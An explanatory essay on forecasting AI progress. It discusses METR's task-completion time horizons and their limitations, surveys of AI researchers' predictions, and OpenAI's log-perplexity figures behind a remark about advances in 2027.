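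The people who build such models say that they did not design the intelligence in them. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", which is training a network to predict a very large body of data.

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, have had partial success. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps by which a version of Claude produced particular answers. They found, for example, that it chose a rhyming word before writing the line that would end with it. They reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured just part of the computation. Unlike physiologists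 studying a brain, these researchers can record every number in the network and repeat any run exactly, so lack of access cannot be the main obstacle.

Shannon had foreseen part of this in 1961. He suggested that efficient machines for translation or pattern recognition might need an organisation in which no single component has a simple, easily described function. Today's neural networks are largely organised this way. He also thought designing such a machine would be very hard and take "very penetrating insights". Engineers did need some good ideas, but they avoided most of the design problem by letting training find the organisation.

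A forecaster who expected capable machines only after a theory of the brain would have set the date much too late. It would be just as wrong to treat today's machines as a sign that such a theory is close. Not understanding how these systems work is a reason to worry about relying on them, but it is little reason to expect their progress to stop. It does make that progress harder to forecast, because nobody has a theory that predicts what the next model will be able to do.

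### Extending a measured trend

Forecasters without a theory can still measure something and extend the trend. Turing did this when he estimated how much storage computers would have by 2000, and his estimate was far more accurate than his guess that somebody would have programmed one to hold a conversation by then.

Armstrong and Sotala call these two kinds of progress "grind" and "insight". Ordinary work by many engineers produces fairly steady improvement, which forecasters can project. Insights don't come at a steady rate, and Armstrong and Sotala give a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example. They criticise forecasts that simply calculate when computers will match the brain's processing power, because these hold only if no new ideas are needed. Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all of this type.

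The best-known measured trend in AI today comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures what models can do, whereas the older forecasts measured only hardware. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long the successful attempts take.
2. An AI model attempts each task six times.
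3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed.

One can write the curve as:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and β determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's "50 per cent time horizon". It measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people. A model's success rate can differ widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

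In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, reported that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anyone who extended that trend for another 20 months would have predicted:

50 minutes × 2^(20/7) ≈ 360 minutes

That is six hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours by then, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The extrapolation was too low by a factor of more than four. The comparison is rough, because METR had added harder tasks in the meantime, but the error arose mainly because the growth rate changed, which a projection of the old rate could not have predicted.

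Still, the forecast named a quantity and a date, so anyone can see how far off it was and in which direction. Simon's 1957 prediction that machines would handle every problem people do in "a visible future" gave no date, so it can't be checked in the same way.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that multiplying the length of a task by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rises steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If this is right, the rapid growth since early 2025 is more impressive than it looks from the raw numbers, because it took place in the range where longer tasks are harder for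 AI.

The level of the horizon is also less certain than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in those times as large as the normal difference between one person and another would make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3.

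There may also be too few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two more successes could raise a model's score considerably. AI companies train their models on tasks like these because they are commercially valuable. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

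The most important limitation is that most of the tasks have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that required more judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

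Time horizons measured on real work are also lower. According to Huxiu, OpenAI reported that the share of two- to four-hour tasks its agents completed independently rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. This implies a 50 per cent horizon of roughly three hours inside the company, about a ninth of METR's highest figure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at an 80 per cent success rate and found that estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times the horizon OpenAI had seen in its own work and 41 times Google's.

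Part of that gap may come from the estimates, since he inferred them from scores on a different index. The 80 per cent horizon is also sensitive to the slope of the curve as well as to h, since it equals h × (1/4)^(1/β) in the formula above. METR (2026) acknowledges that a model which gets better at the hardest tasks can end up with a *lower* 80 per cent horizon, because those successes flatten the curve. But even without Naam's ratios, the doubling of success rates at OpenAI within seven months suggests that performance on real work is improving quickly from a much lower starting point.

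A trend line cannot show where growth will stop, because growth that will eventually level off looks exponential in its early stages. METR has not fitted a curve that levels off, because small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

### Forecasts that came too late

Shannon warned in 1963 that prophecies are often "far too conservative" because people extend the past in a straight line, while science and technology tend to grow exponentially. Most people take the opposite lesson from that decade, that forecasts were too optimistic.

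Surveys of AI researchers now provide a way to check forecasts. In 2023, Katja Grace and several colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when AI would be able to do 39 tasks. The researchers gave AI an even chance of doing most of them within ten years, but expected mathematics to take much longer. Their typical answer was 22 years (about 2045) for proving theorems that top journals would publish, and 27 years (about 2050) for solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem.

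Mathematicians working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, three years after the survey, so it is debatable whether a machine solved it by itself. The forecast for publishable theorems has failed more clearly. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) says that one of OpenAI's models has been producing "groundbreaking results in mathematics".

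These forecasts were probabilities, so an early success does not prove them unreasonable. It would also be unfair to judge the whole survey by its worst misses, just as it is unfair to judge the forecasts of the 1960s by those of Simon and Minsky. For instance, the researchers gave an even chance that a robot would install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, and this could still turn out to be too early.

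The survey answers also suggest that the researchers may not have had stable opinions about dates. They gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey only a year before. But they gave 2116 as the even-chance date for automating every human occupation. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see how both answers could be right.

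Some recent forecasts have expected progress too soon. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of little more than two hours. He concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate. By the following May, METR was testing models with time horizons near the 16-hour limit of its tasks, so the fast progress he described apparently came less than a year late.

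Applying the first lesson in 2023, by adding ten years to each of the researchers' dates, would have made the forecasts about mathematics less accurate. The experience of the 1960s may have contributed to the error. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the field's earlier excesses. Their caution was right for the methods of the 1970s, but it isn't necessarily right for those of the 2020s.

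### OpenAI's remark about 2027

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki wrote that "we could conceivably see a similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. He was comparing pretraining to mathematics, where OpenAI's models had recently begun to produce important results.

Taken literally, this is not a dated forecast, because "could conceivably" would still be true if nothing happened in 2027, or ever. It resembles Minsky's 1961 statement that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". Pachocki had said something similar but firmer in September. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls realising in 2023 that "we will actually see machines meaningfully smarter than ourselves in our lifetime". The resemblance to Minsky is not evidence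 that Pachocki is wrong, and Pachocki can point to measurements that Minsky did not have.

Pachocki's remark calls for caution because talk of an avalanche may attract investors and staff to OpenAI. But he made it in an article that called on companies to agree on shared safety measures, and he published figures that help OpenAI's competitors. He may have had reasons to exaggerate the pace or to play it down, so it is more useful to look at the figures than to guess at his motives.

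OpenAI's measure is log-perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. The model that began to produce the mathematical results scored about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token was 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 47 per cent for this later model.

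In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published scores, leaving out an internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The second line covers less than a year. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when scores reach 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take five or six months at the new rate, or about three years at the old one.

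These figures may be unreliable for several reasons. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect the scores. The collection of code is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

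The measure also misses a good deal of progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored similarly, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training, which teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones did overall.

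Better prediction also has no known relation to particular abilities. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI's expectation about 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore weaker than a projection of the score itself, because it infers something unmeasured from a measured quantity, as Turing did when he predicted conversational ability from storage capacity.

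The comparison with mathematics uses a demonstration in one field as a sign of success in another. It has some merit, because a researcher can test a new training method by measuring the loss, much as Lean can check a proof. But each test of a large model is slow and expensive, and somebody has to decide which methods are worth testing. METR found models weakest at that kind of judgement. There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up the work. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration at Anthropic, though METR had no decisive evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times.

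OpenAI could easily turn the remark into a testable forecast, for example that one of its models will score below 0.68 on the same collection of code by the end of 2027. Starting from 0.76 in November 2026, the score would fall to about 0.59 by then at the rate since February, but only to about 0.74 at the earlier rate.
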